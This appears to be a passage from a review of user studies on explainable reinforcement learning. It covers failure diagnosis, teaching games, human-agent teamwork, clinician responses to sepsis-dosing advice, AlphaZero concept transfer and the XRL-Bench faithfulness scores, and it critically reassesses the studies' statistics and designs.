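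Some of these results would be cheap to check. If the advantage of experiential sentences over no explanation is as large as first estimated, a study with about 31 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. First estimates are often too high, so it would be safer to plan for an advantage half that size, which would take about 150 people per group. Paying 300 participants the original $3.75 each would cost about $1,100.

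## Do explanations help people find faults, learn a task or work with an agent?

Explanations have helped lay people work out why an agent failed while they could see the explanation, and have helped beginners score better in two games. The evidence that explanations improve teamwork is much weaker, and experienced players may do worse when given them. These findings come from a handful of experiments, several of which had 15 or fewer people in each condition.

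### Finding out why an agent failed

A world model is an agent's learned prediction of how its surroundings will change after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model that runs the prediction backwards. The user says what the agent should have done, and the model generates a picture of the state in which the agent would have done it. If someone has moved the stove, for example, the picture might show it in its old place.

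In the coffee-making test, 37 people saw these pictures next to snapshots of the failed attempt, and 33 people saw only the snapshots. The table shows how many of them named the cause correctly.

| What the researchers did | With the pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
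| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four failures | 65% | 27% |

The difference is significant for each failure separately (the largest p-value is 0.006), so the result doesn't depend on treating several answers from one person as independent. The first failure was the hardest. Only one person without the pictures found its cause, when guessing would have produced about two correct answers. People presumably looked for a missing ingredient and didn't suspect an object unrelated to coffee.

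The group with the pictures also reported a lower workload and more trust in the agent (p = 0.034), although they had just watched it fail all four times.

However, the experiment made it easy for the pictures to help. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that any alteration would confuse it. The pictures therefore showed roughly what the kitchen looked like before the researchers altered it. The control group had no picture of the original kitchen, and a photograph of it might have helped them just as much, without any world model. A test with an agent trained in many kitchens would show more clearly what the method adds, because there would be no single original kitchen to photograph.

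*ACTER* explains a failure by changing the agent's past actions instead of its surroundings. Gajcin and Dusparic applied it to crashes on a simulated highway, where it searches for a slightly different version of the car's last five actions that would have avoided the crash. It favours versions that change few actions, change recent ones, and still avoid the crash if the other cars behave differently. It found at least one such version for 89 per cent of the 247 crashes.

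Of the sixty lay people in the user study, half saw full explanations, which named an action to change and what the car should have done instead. The other half saw only which action to change. Everyone studied ten crashes with explanations, then answered questions about nine new crashes without them. The full-explanation group identified the action to change 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.2 per cent for the other group, a difference of one answer in 270. They found a way to prevent the crash 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 18.5 per cent for the other group.

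They still rated their explanations as more useful and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, but the evidence for it is thin. The tests were one-sided, participants rated eight things, and none of the eight differences would remain significant after Holm's correction.

### Why did only one of the two methods help?

The most important difference is probably when people had the explanation. Singh and colleagues' participants could look at the pictures while they answered. The participants in the highway study had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, and advice to brake two steps before one crash is of little use in the next, where the other cars are in different positions. If they had been able to see the full explanation while answering, they could have read the answer from it. The people in the coffee study might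 have lost their lead if they had faced a fifth failure without pictures.

The comparison groups also differed. Both groups in the highway study had learned which action to change, so it isn't surprising that they identified it equally well. More informatively, people who had also seen ten examples of what to do instead were no better at preventing a crash. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either version taught people anything. A guess would be right 20 per cent of the time if the test listed all five past actions, and people may have reached 42 per cent just by watching the cars.

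Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex, because people had to connect several actions and states with an outcome. This is plausible, since in the kitchen one object was out of place and stayed there, whereas on the highway everything moved. The content of the explanations may also matter. A picture points to a particular object, but people shown a better action for one crash have to work out a general rule from it, such as leaving more space before changing lanes.

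Neither study varied any of these factors separately. A highway experiment could do this by adding a group without explanations, letting half of each group keep the explanation during the test, and including some crashes that depend on a single action. Until someone runs that experiment, the kitchen result is the better guide for a head porter whose robot has stopped outside the lift, because she will have the explanation on her screen. The highway result is more relevant to someone who has to prevent the next failure without help.

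### Learning to play from an agent

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether an agent's explanations can make people better at the agent's task. In Connect 4, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid, and the first to line up four wins. Their system describes what a move achieves, for example "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

Seventy-five beginners played three scored games, watched an expert agent play three, and then played three more. They were in five groups of 15, which differed only in what they saw while the agent played. Their score was their average points per move. A win earned 10 points, blocking an opponent's win earned 5, and taking the centre or making three in a row earned 1.

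| What people saw with the agent's moves | Change in points per move |
|---|---|
| No extra information | −0.04 |
| The move in words | −0.04 |
| The move and its value compared with other moves | −0.10 |
| The move and reasons chosen by the system | +0.22 |
| The move and reasons chosen by the researchers' rules | +0.26 |

Watching three expert games without reasons apparently taught people nothing. People given the system's reasons scored 0.25 points more per move than the group with no extra information, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. This is equivalent to blocking one more win every 20 moves.

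However, this score favours the explanations because it rewards what they mention. Someone who read about "center dominance" several times and then kept playing in the middle column would earn more points even if she lost every game. The number of wins would have been a more neutral measure.

The explanations also may not give the agent's actual reasons for its moves. The system learned to match positions and moves with descriptions that the researchers had generated from rules about the board, so a description can correctly state that a move blocks a win even if the agent chose it for another reason. This hardly matters for teaching, because blocking a win is good advice either way. But then half a page of tips might teach beginners as much as commentary on the agent's moves, which the study didn't test. The study shows that reasons can teach people more than moves or numbers do, but not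 that people learned how the policy works.

Das and colleagues also tested 105 people on Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently on a pad. The same kind of explanation failed here, giving a similar list of reasons at almost every step, such as moving closer to the centre, slowing down and tilting less. The researchers then shortened the explanations in two ways. Filtering removed reasons that weren't urgent at that moment, and grouping combined repetitive steps into one instruction, such as alternating the two side engines for the next four steps.

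People who saw explanations with both changes improved by 0.16 points per move, while the group with no extra information got worse by 0.05, a significant difference. People who saw explanations with grouping alone improved by 0.10, which is nearly three quarters of the full advantage over the group with no extra information. Das and colleagues conclude that both changes are crucial, but with 15 people per group, the study was too small to show whether filtering adds anything.

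In both games, people in every group, including those who had seen no explanations, tended to agree that they had improved.

### Teaching a robot

Explanations can also help people correct an agent. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee. People guide the arm by hand, and the robot infers the reward from these demonstrations. If the mug's distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, they don't show whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy keeping the mug upright to control it. The method detects such features, and the robot names the uncertain feature before asking for more demonstrations.

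Twelve people tried three versions of the request on a real robot arm. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, first carried the mug the way it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then scored the robot's preferred movements from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). The score rose by 0.021 after the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. The advantage of naming the feature was highly significant (p < 0.001) but only about 4 per cent of the scale.

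Most of this advantage depended on how the learning algorithm used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm treated the new demonstrations as mainly about that feature and weighted them accordingly. Without this weighting, the measure fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

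The explanation changed what people did. They reported concentrating on the feature it named, and they let the other features vary more. When they watched the robot's own attempt instead, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. The explanation may therefore be useful mainly because the robot can then treat a correction as being about the named feature. The explanation is close to a simple request such as "show me how far to stay from the laptop", which would presumably work as well.

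The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right feature. If it named the wrong one in practice, the weighting could do harm. Participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five the robot's own attempt and two the plain request. One participant liked the robot's attempt because correcting an existing movement was easier than planning a new one.

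### Working beside an agent

People who work with an agent have to follow an explanation while doing their own job. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured separately whether explanations improved understanding and whether they improved teamwork. In the video game Minecraft, a robot gathered wood and stone while a person built a house. The screen showed either no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current action, or the decision tree behind its choices with the active branch highlighted.

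In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition, with a break for questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them answer questions about how the robot made its decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their ability to predict what it would do.

The tree improved understanding, but teams that had it did not build the house fastest. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house once in each condition. The researchers classed the 13 who had been slower at building it alone as "novices" and the 17 who had been faster as "experts". Novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the screen showed the robot's inference about what they were doing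 as well as its own policy.

Participants still rated the robot with the tree as a better teammate and more intelligent than the robot without explanations. Scores on a workload questionnaire didn't differ significantly between conditions, so they provide no evidence of the extra effort that may have slowed the experts down.

Paleja and colleagues chose the split between novices and experts after looking at the building times, and the groups were small, so the comparison needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. They also wrote the robot's policy by hand, using trees with only four endpoints, and adjusted it in a pilot study so that the robot would cooperate well. A learned policy may surprise people more, which would make explanations more useful, but it may also be harder to summarise.

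### What the Overcooked scores can show

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Fernandes and Sardinha, used a learned policy in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. One part of the policy picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. The explanations announced the current subtask in text or speech. Pilot users couldn't follow a constant stream of announcements, so the researchers limited announcements to one every six seconds.

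Each of the 38 participants played four rounds of 80 seconds. The 14 people without explanations scored 125.00 on average, and the 24 people with explanations scored 114.17 (p = 0.136).

The lower score with explanations is weak evidence of harm, because a gap at least this large would appear in about one in seven such experiments even if explanations made no difference. But the result doesn't show that they make no difference. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, from 25 points worse to 4 points better. For players like these in this kitchen layout, explanations could therefore cause a serious loss or a small gain, but we can rule out a gain of more than about 4 points with the usual confidence.

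The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.86 standard deviations, or about 18 points. Detecting an effect as large as the one observed would take about 61 people per group. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds, so the experiment partly measured the effect of messages that people didn't read.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. Scores rose by 9.3 points per round with explanations and by 4.6 without them (p = 0.087). The people with explanations may instead have improved faster because they started further behind. If the average scores cover all four rounds, these rates imply that they were about 18 points behind in the first round and 4 in the last. Early explanations may have distracted them, or weaker players may have ended up in their groups by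 chance. The rates are also uncertain. The published abstract of the same experiment gives a rate of 5.4 points for people without explanations and a p-value of 0.158. The abstract's statistics imply that this calculation included 37 people instead of 38, so one player may explain the difference.

The full version also reports that people who heard spoken explanations felt a weaker bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation (p = 0.003). The abstract reported no significant differences on the same questionnaires, so the analysis must have changed between versions, and the finding needs an independent test.

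### When people understand but can't act on it

Time pressure is one obstacle to using explanations. In the first Minecraft experiment, people could study the tree while they watched, and the recording stopped for the questions. In the second, studying the tree took time away from building. In Lunar Lander, people studied the explanations before playing, but only the shortened ones significantly helped them. A porter with five seconds to override a turn faces similar time pressure if her panel shows six reward bars. She could study them before her shift, when she doesn't also have to attend to the parcels.

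Skill can reduce the benefit as well. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot's cooperative behaviour already matched what the experts expected, so the explanations took up their attention and gave them little new information. Fernandes and Sardinha offer a similar account of their players, who were mostly experienced gamers. Neither study tested this idea directly, but researchers could do so by pairing experts with a robot that behaves unexpectedly. If the idea is right, the explanations should then help them. It would also mean that the veteran head porter benefits from the bars only when the robot is about to do something odd.

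An explanation may also describe something too short-lived to plan around. The Overcooked policy chose its subtask again at every step, so an announcement that the agent was fetching an onion could be true when it appeared and out of date a moment later. One player noticed that, in the last two rounds, the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another. Such explanations are faithful to the policy, but a teammate who relies on them can end up in the wrong place.

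Even a lasting and well-understood explanation is of little use to someone who cannot respond to it. Another Overcooked player said that real coordination was impossible because "I couldn't tell it to act differently". Participants in Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates, by contrast, could accept or reject each update, so they could immediately use what they learned from a demonstration to change the outcome.

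Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people change the policy itself. They first showed why someone might want to, using an Overcooked kitchen where passing ingredients across the counter is an efficient strategy. When a person tried this with a publicly available agent, the agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining time and the team scored nothing. Even a person who understood the agent perfectly could have scored only by adopting its less efficient strategy of working separately.

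The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train policies as decision trees, and simplified the trees without changing the agents' behaviour. Between rounds, users could inspect and edit their teammate's tree. In an experiment with 50 people, teams that could edit the tree improved significantly over repeated rounds and did better than teams that had a readable policy but couldn't edit it. Editing a tree sensibly requires reading it, so the result supports combining explanation with control but doesn't show how much each contributes.

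However, policies that users couldn't inspect were easier to train and led to better team performance than the readable ones. A simple strategy that the researchers programmed by hand did better than all of the learned policies. Users' ability to understand and control the readable policies did not make up for those policies being weaker teammates, so an office that replaces its robot with a more readable one may deliver fewer parcels.

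For the delivery robot, researchers could separate the effects of the reward bars and a button for changing the route by giving some porters the bars, some the button, some both and some neither. If the bars help only the porters who also have the button, the bars didn't help earlier because porters couldn't change the route. If porters with the button do equally well without the bars, the developers can leave the bars out.

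## Do explanations help developers and domain experts?

Developers have found more faults using one explanation system than using another. But physicians followed an agent's advice about as often with an explanation as without one. The main experiments tested 7 developers, fewer than 150 intensive-care clinicians and 4 chess grandmasters. Only two experiments, both with clinicians, included a condition that showed the agent's advice without an explanation.

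### Developers looking for faults

After their interviews with practitioners, Wu and colleagues tested LangXRL on 14 people. Seven were developers (four engineers, two graduate students and a professor), and the other seven were end users of the models these developers had built.

LangXRL detects the objects in the agent's view, hides them one at a time and measures how much the policy's choice of action changes. It traces the strongest chain of influence through the preceding moments and turns it into a sentence explaining, for example, that the car saw a pedestrian moving right and braked to avoid them. Participants also used the earlier method by Ehsan and colleagues, which learns to write explanations from human examples.

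In one task, the agents controlled 150 cars in a driving simulation, and in the other they fought a small battle in StarCraft II. In each task, the researchers overrode the agents' decisions at ten moments and asked the developers to report anything abnormal. In the driving task, the seven developers found 87.1 per cent of the planted errors (61 of 70) with LangXRL and 66.2 per cent with the earlier method. The StarCraft results were similar.

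The developers also reported 33 driving decisions that the researchers hadn't altered, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal. These 27 may be better evidence than the planted errors, because the planted errors did not come from the policy. LangXRL finds the causes of an action by examining the policy, so when the researchers substitute a different action, the causes are likely not to match it. One developer described using this kind of mismatch in StarCraft to tell that something had gone wrong, as when the system highlighted a unit's low health but the unit attacked instead of hiding. A real fault may produce no mismatch. For example, when the delivery robot turns because it overestimates the danger of an empty lobby, the reason given matches the turn.

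The design of the comparison also favoured LangXRL. Its users could replay the scene, see which past moments mattered and edit what the agent had observed, while the earlier method gave them only plain text. Users might have found as many errors by testing the agent with edited observations, without any written explanations. Wu and colleagues included no condition without explanations, reported no significance tests and did not say which system people used first. If people used LangXRL second, practice could account for part of its lead.

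Some of the numbers are also doubtful. It is impossible to find exactly 66.2 per cent of 70 errors, since 46 would be 65.7 per cent and 47 would be 67.1. In a further test, all 14 participants controlled one car or one StarCraft unit alongside the agents. They completed 90.3 per cent of drives after using LangXRL and 68.4 per cent after using the earlier method. They won 65.2 per cent of battles after LangXRL and 51.5 per cent after the earlier method. The abstract gives the gains as 25.1 and 16.9 per cent, which match neither the differences (21.9 and 13.7 points) nor the relative increases (32 and 27 per cent).

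Wu and colleagues meant these drives and battles to reflect all three of the developers' goals, but the scores don't show which goal a system served. The only separate evidence on finding limitations and supporting end users is ratings and comments. Developers gave LangXRL a median of 6 out of 7 for helping them find an agent's limitations, against 5 for the earlier method. One developer noticed that the StarCraft agents rarely used information more than three steps old and suggested a different type of network, but the study didn't test whether that would fix the problem. Participants found LangXRL's explanations slightly harder to understand than the earlier ones (4.5 against 5), but developers found more errors with them, so the explanations that were easier to understand were not the more useful ones for debugging.

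### Debugging by people who aren't developers

Other researchers have tested debugging tools on people who don't build agents professionally. The *ASQ-IT* debugging study had 13 participants from a university. Eight used ASQ-IT, which lets users query an agent's behaviour and watch matching clips, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The researchers made the first group larger to learn how people used the new system. With groups this small, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at least 1.6 standard deviations.

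HIGHLIGHTS was a reasonable system to compare with ASQ-IT. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later account of ASQ-IT, points out that both describe the whole policy and produce video. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether users or an algorithm should choose the clips. The researchers chose debugging because they expected repeated exploration to help with it, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

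*Interactive Explanations* (2021), a separate project, asked 13 people to repair a bot that plays Super Mario Bros. Eight had a background in computer science, three in design and two in the humanities, and none was an expert in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the bot on the game's first level, then built a new level where it would fail at three points. These failures came from the policy itself, as they would in a developer's work. But the participants knew the bot couldn't finish the level, whereas a developer rarely knows whether any faults remain.

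Such participants can show whether a tool is usable, but not whether it would save an engineer time, because engineers already have other ways to find faults, such as reading the training logs or running the agent in a simpler environment. A study of real developers would have to let the comparison group use those methods too.

### Doctors and recommended doses

The largest experiments with domain experts concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that Komorowski and colleagues trained on the records of 17,083 patients, recommends doses of both. It uses vital signs and test results to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then picks the combination of doses with the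 highest estimated value in that state.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested this system's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed doses for 12 patients. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

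| What doctors saw besides the medical data | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI's doses and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The table shows how much the doses differed, in either direction, from those doctors gave the same patients without extra information. The AI's advice significantly changed both doses. Adding an explanation made almost no further difference, and doctors spent about the same time on each case in every condition.

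Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Their ratings didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so the ratings would not have shown which doctors' prescriptions the explanations influenced.

The content of the explanations is one likely reason for the result. Each explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the assigned state, and some doctors complained that these measurements made no physiological sense. A doctor could learn from this list why the AI grouped the patient with certain others, but not why it preferred one dose to another. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against explanations that compare the expected results of different actions.

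Nagendran and colleagues could measure only how far prescriptions moved, not whether they improved, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. If an explanation persuaded doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, patients would be better off, but the average change in prescriptions could stay the same. The researchers also didn't test whether the two AI conditions were equivalent, so the explanations may still have had a small effect.

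### Higher ratings, same decisions

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) also used the AI Clinician, but gave doctors a more informative explanation. They retrained the system on newer records and recruited 24 intensive-care clinicians from an American hospital group. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four patients. They saw the first patient without AI advice and the second with a recommendation in words. For the third, a chart also showed the measurements that had most influenced which state the system assigned to the patient. For the fourth, a different chart compared five treatments by the AI's estimated value and showed how often clinicians had chosen each one.

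Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came in words alone (p = 0.018). They also said the chart version increased their confidence more (p < 0.001). But they chose the AI's treatment about 42 per cent of the time (10 of 24 decisions) in each of the three AI conditions, compared with 33 per cent (8 of 24) when they hadn't seen its advice. Each clinician made one decision per condition, so the margin of error on each percentage is about 20 points either way, and the charts could have had a substantial effect that the study missed.

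Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and the clinicians may have been right, so the low agreement isn't necessarily a failure. All participants also saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the higher ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

The recordings show much that a count of agreements misses. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by planning to start the vasopressor an hour or two later if fluids didn't work. Explanations changed individual decisions in both directions, and such changes can cancel out in the agreement rate. One clinician had wanted to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing the chart of alternatives. Another rejected the advice because they couldn't see why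 low blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors.

Only someone with medical knowledge could have raised that second objection. Clinicians also noticed that the AI's fluid doses were oddly low. One said of 75 ml over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Eleven said that before settling a disagreement with the AI, they would want to examine the patient, for instance by raising a leg to see how the circulation responds. An explanation of the AI's reasons can't supply the findings of an examination, but it could help a doctor see which examination would resolve the disagreement.

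Clinicians also rated the cases about one point more difficult with the chart of alternatives than with no AI. The researchers suggest that the charts made them consider more factors. That could help when a doctor's first idea is wrong, but it adds work on a busy ward when the first idea is right.

### Stopping dangerous advice

Explanations could be most valuable when the advice is dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each physician treated six patients. The researchers wrote the AI's advice and made it unsafe for two patients by recommending extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians chose doses, saw the advice, and then said whether they would stop the AI if it were about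 to give its recommended doses automatically.

The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, 2 of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

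Every recommendation came with four explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. One compared the values of the recommended and alternative doses, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. A third listed the most important measurements, and the fourth listed the most influential past cases. Physicians may have recognised the extreme doses without reading any of the explanations.

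Eye-tracking glasses gave some indication of whether physicians read the explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians whose eyes the glasses could follow reliably. They looked at the AI's screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 glances with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though the researchers acknowledge that 19 people were too few to rule out a real difference. There was also no correlation between how useful physicians said an explanation was and how much they looked at it.

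The results don't rule out that explanations can protect patients from bad advice, because the researchers showed the same explanations for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A real explanation of an overdose might have contained an obvious error, such as an absurd prediction about the patient's survival, but these explanations contained no such errors. Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. It would be even more informative with moderately bad advice, which doctors are less likely to reject at a glance.

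### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Experts may also want to learn from an agent that is better than they are. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that grandmasters didn't already know.

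The researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. For each comparison, they searched the neural network's internal activity for a pattern, which they called a concept, that was stronger along the preferred sequence. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then found other positions with the same pattern and turned them into puzzles.

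Four grandmasters each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are thanked in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper.

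| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but gains and losses of whole puzzles in those proportions can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The p-value is then about 0.02 at best, so the gain is still significant but much less certain than the reported standard error implies.

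The experiment had no control group, so the players may have improved for a different reason. They may have learned from the first round that the obvious move was usually wrong and started looking for strange ones. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who search for hidden ideas anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles between the rounds at random, but with four per concept in each round, one set could still be easier by chance.

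The researchers did include a control when they taught weaker versions of AlphaZero. Some versions learned from examples of a concept and others from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The first group learned more and also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was general. Part of what the grandmasters learned may also have been general. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could have tested for this by adding final puzzles on concepts the player hadn't studied. If a player improved equally on both kinds of puzzle, they would have learned about AlphaZero's general style, or about chess puzzles, rather than the particular concept.

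The players saw only positions and the moves AlphaZero would play, with no names or descriptions for the concepts. Teaching this way probably works only with experts. After seeing AlphaZero's answer to one puzzle, a grandmaster could explain in detail how its quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared an advance elsewhere. But the beginners who watched an expert agent play Connect 4 without being given reasons learned nothing measurable.

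### Air traffic controllers

Like the doctors, air traffic controllers must judge advice that may be wrong, but they have less time to do it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) considers agents that help keep aircraft out of a no-fly zone. It suggests that controllers could understand a recommendation better if they saw how much an aircraft's speed, altitude and position contributed to it, and notes that the explanation would have to be fast as well as accurate.

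The results from intensive care are a reason for caution. Sivaraman's team used the same technique to produce their chart of measurements, and clinicians liked the chart but didn't follow the advice more often. A controller also needs to know what will happen if she ignores the advice, which a list of contributions doesn't show.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses the separate question of how to assess the agents themselves within a regulated framework. An agent could pass such an assessment and still give explanations that slow controllers down. To measure the explanations' effect, researchers would have to give controllers in a simulator good and bad recommendations, with and without explanations, and record how quickly and how well they responded.

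### A few experts or hundreds of lay people?

If the grandmasters' gains are real, they show that the best players in the world can learn from a machine's examples, which a study of beginners could not show, however large. But four players are too few to estimate how common such gains are. Even if only 47 per cent of top players could improve this way, four chosen at random would all improve about one time in twenty.

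Experts can also find mistakes that lay people would miss. The clinician who objected to 75 ml of fluid had found a problem with how the AI grouped its doses, and one such remark is enough reason to check the design.

Large lay samples are better for measuring modest differences in how well people read a display. Detecting a gain of 0.3 standard deviations requires 175 people per group, which is more developers or physicians than any of these studies recruited in total. But a lay sample of that size wouldn't show whether doctors would prescribe better with the display.

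Researchers can partly make up for a small number of experts by collecting more data from each one. The study with 86 doctors took about 45 minutes per person, and doctors could take part by video. Because every doctor worked in all four conditions, the researchers collected more than a thousand prescribing decisions. These are far more informative than one decision per doctor, although decisions from the same doctor aren't independent.

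Some decisions concern only a handful of experts. If the office building has five head porters, researchers could give each one 80 simulated deliveries, half with the reward bars and half without, in random order. Even if the porters applied some of what they learned from the bars to the deliveries without them, the results would help the building's owner decide which of the five should have the bars. The results wouldn't show whether porters elsewhere would benefit.

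## Can computed scores or simulated users replace participants?

A study could need 175 porters per group to detect a modest benefit from the reward bars, and most office buildings employ fewer than that. Some researchers therefore replace participants with a score computed from the policy and the explanation, while others use a model to simulate the user.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Most computed scores measure only faithfulness, but the porters' manager needs to know about utility.

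### How XRL-Bench scores faithfulness

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods that rate how much each feature of a state mattered to the agent's action. The researchers, who work for the game company NetEase, trained agents for six games, including an online basketball game in which the agent bases its actions on 520 numbers.

One of their faithfulness scores, AIM, tests whether the agent acts differently without the features that the explanation rates as important. Suppose the delivery robot chooses its turn using four numbers: the people in the lobby, the people in the service corridor, the remaining distance and the battery charge. For each of 100 recorded states, researchers set the most important feature to zero, run the policy again and check whether it picks the same turn. They repeat this with the top two features, the top three and all four. For the top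 k features, the calculation is in essence

$$\text{AIM}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i^{(k)})\right]$$

Here N is the number of states, s_i^(k) is state i with its k most important features set to zero, and the bracket equals 1 if the turns match and 0 otherwise. If the turns match in 40, 30, 25 and 25 of the 100 states, the four results are 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25. XRL-Bench combines them into the area under the curve, which is close to their average of 0.30. A low score is good because it means the robot's choice depended on the features the explanation picked out.

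A companion score sets the least important features to zero, which should leave the turn unchanged, so a high score is good. Two other scores add a little random noise to the features and measure how much the policy's output changes.

However, zero is not a neutral value. A lobby value of zero means an empty room, which the robot meets every Sunday, but a robot with zero battery can't move. The policy may never have encountered that state in training, so its choice there is poor evidence of how it chooses during ordinary deliveries.

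The scores can also conflict. The table shows results for Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The last column measures how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly.

| Method | Same action, important features zeroed (low is good) | Same action, unimportant features zeroed (high is good) | Output change, noise on important features (high is good) | Output change, noise on unimportant features (low is good) | Instability (low is good) |
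|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP had the best results of the seven methods when the researchers set features to zero. But adding noise to the features it rated important changed the output less than adding noise to those it rated unimportant, so by that test its ratings were backwards. TabularLIME had the worst AIM score but did almost as well as the best method on the noise tests. Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. But TabularSHAP is their own method, so an independent team should decide which tests to trust.

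A useless explanation can also score well. A panel that showed the same bars whatever the robot did would get a perfect score for stability.

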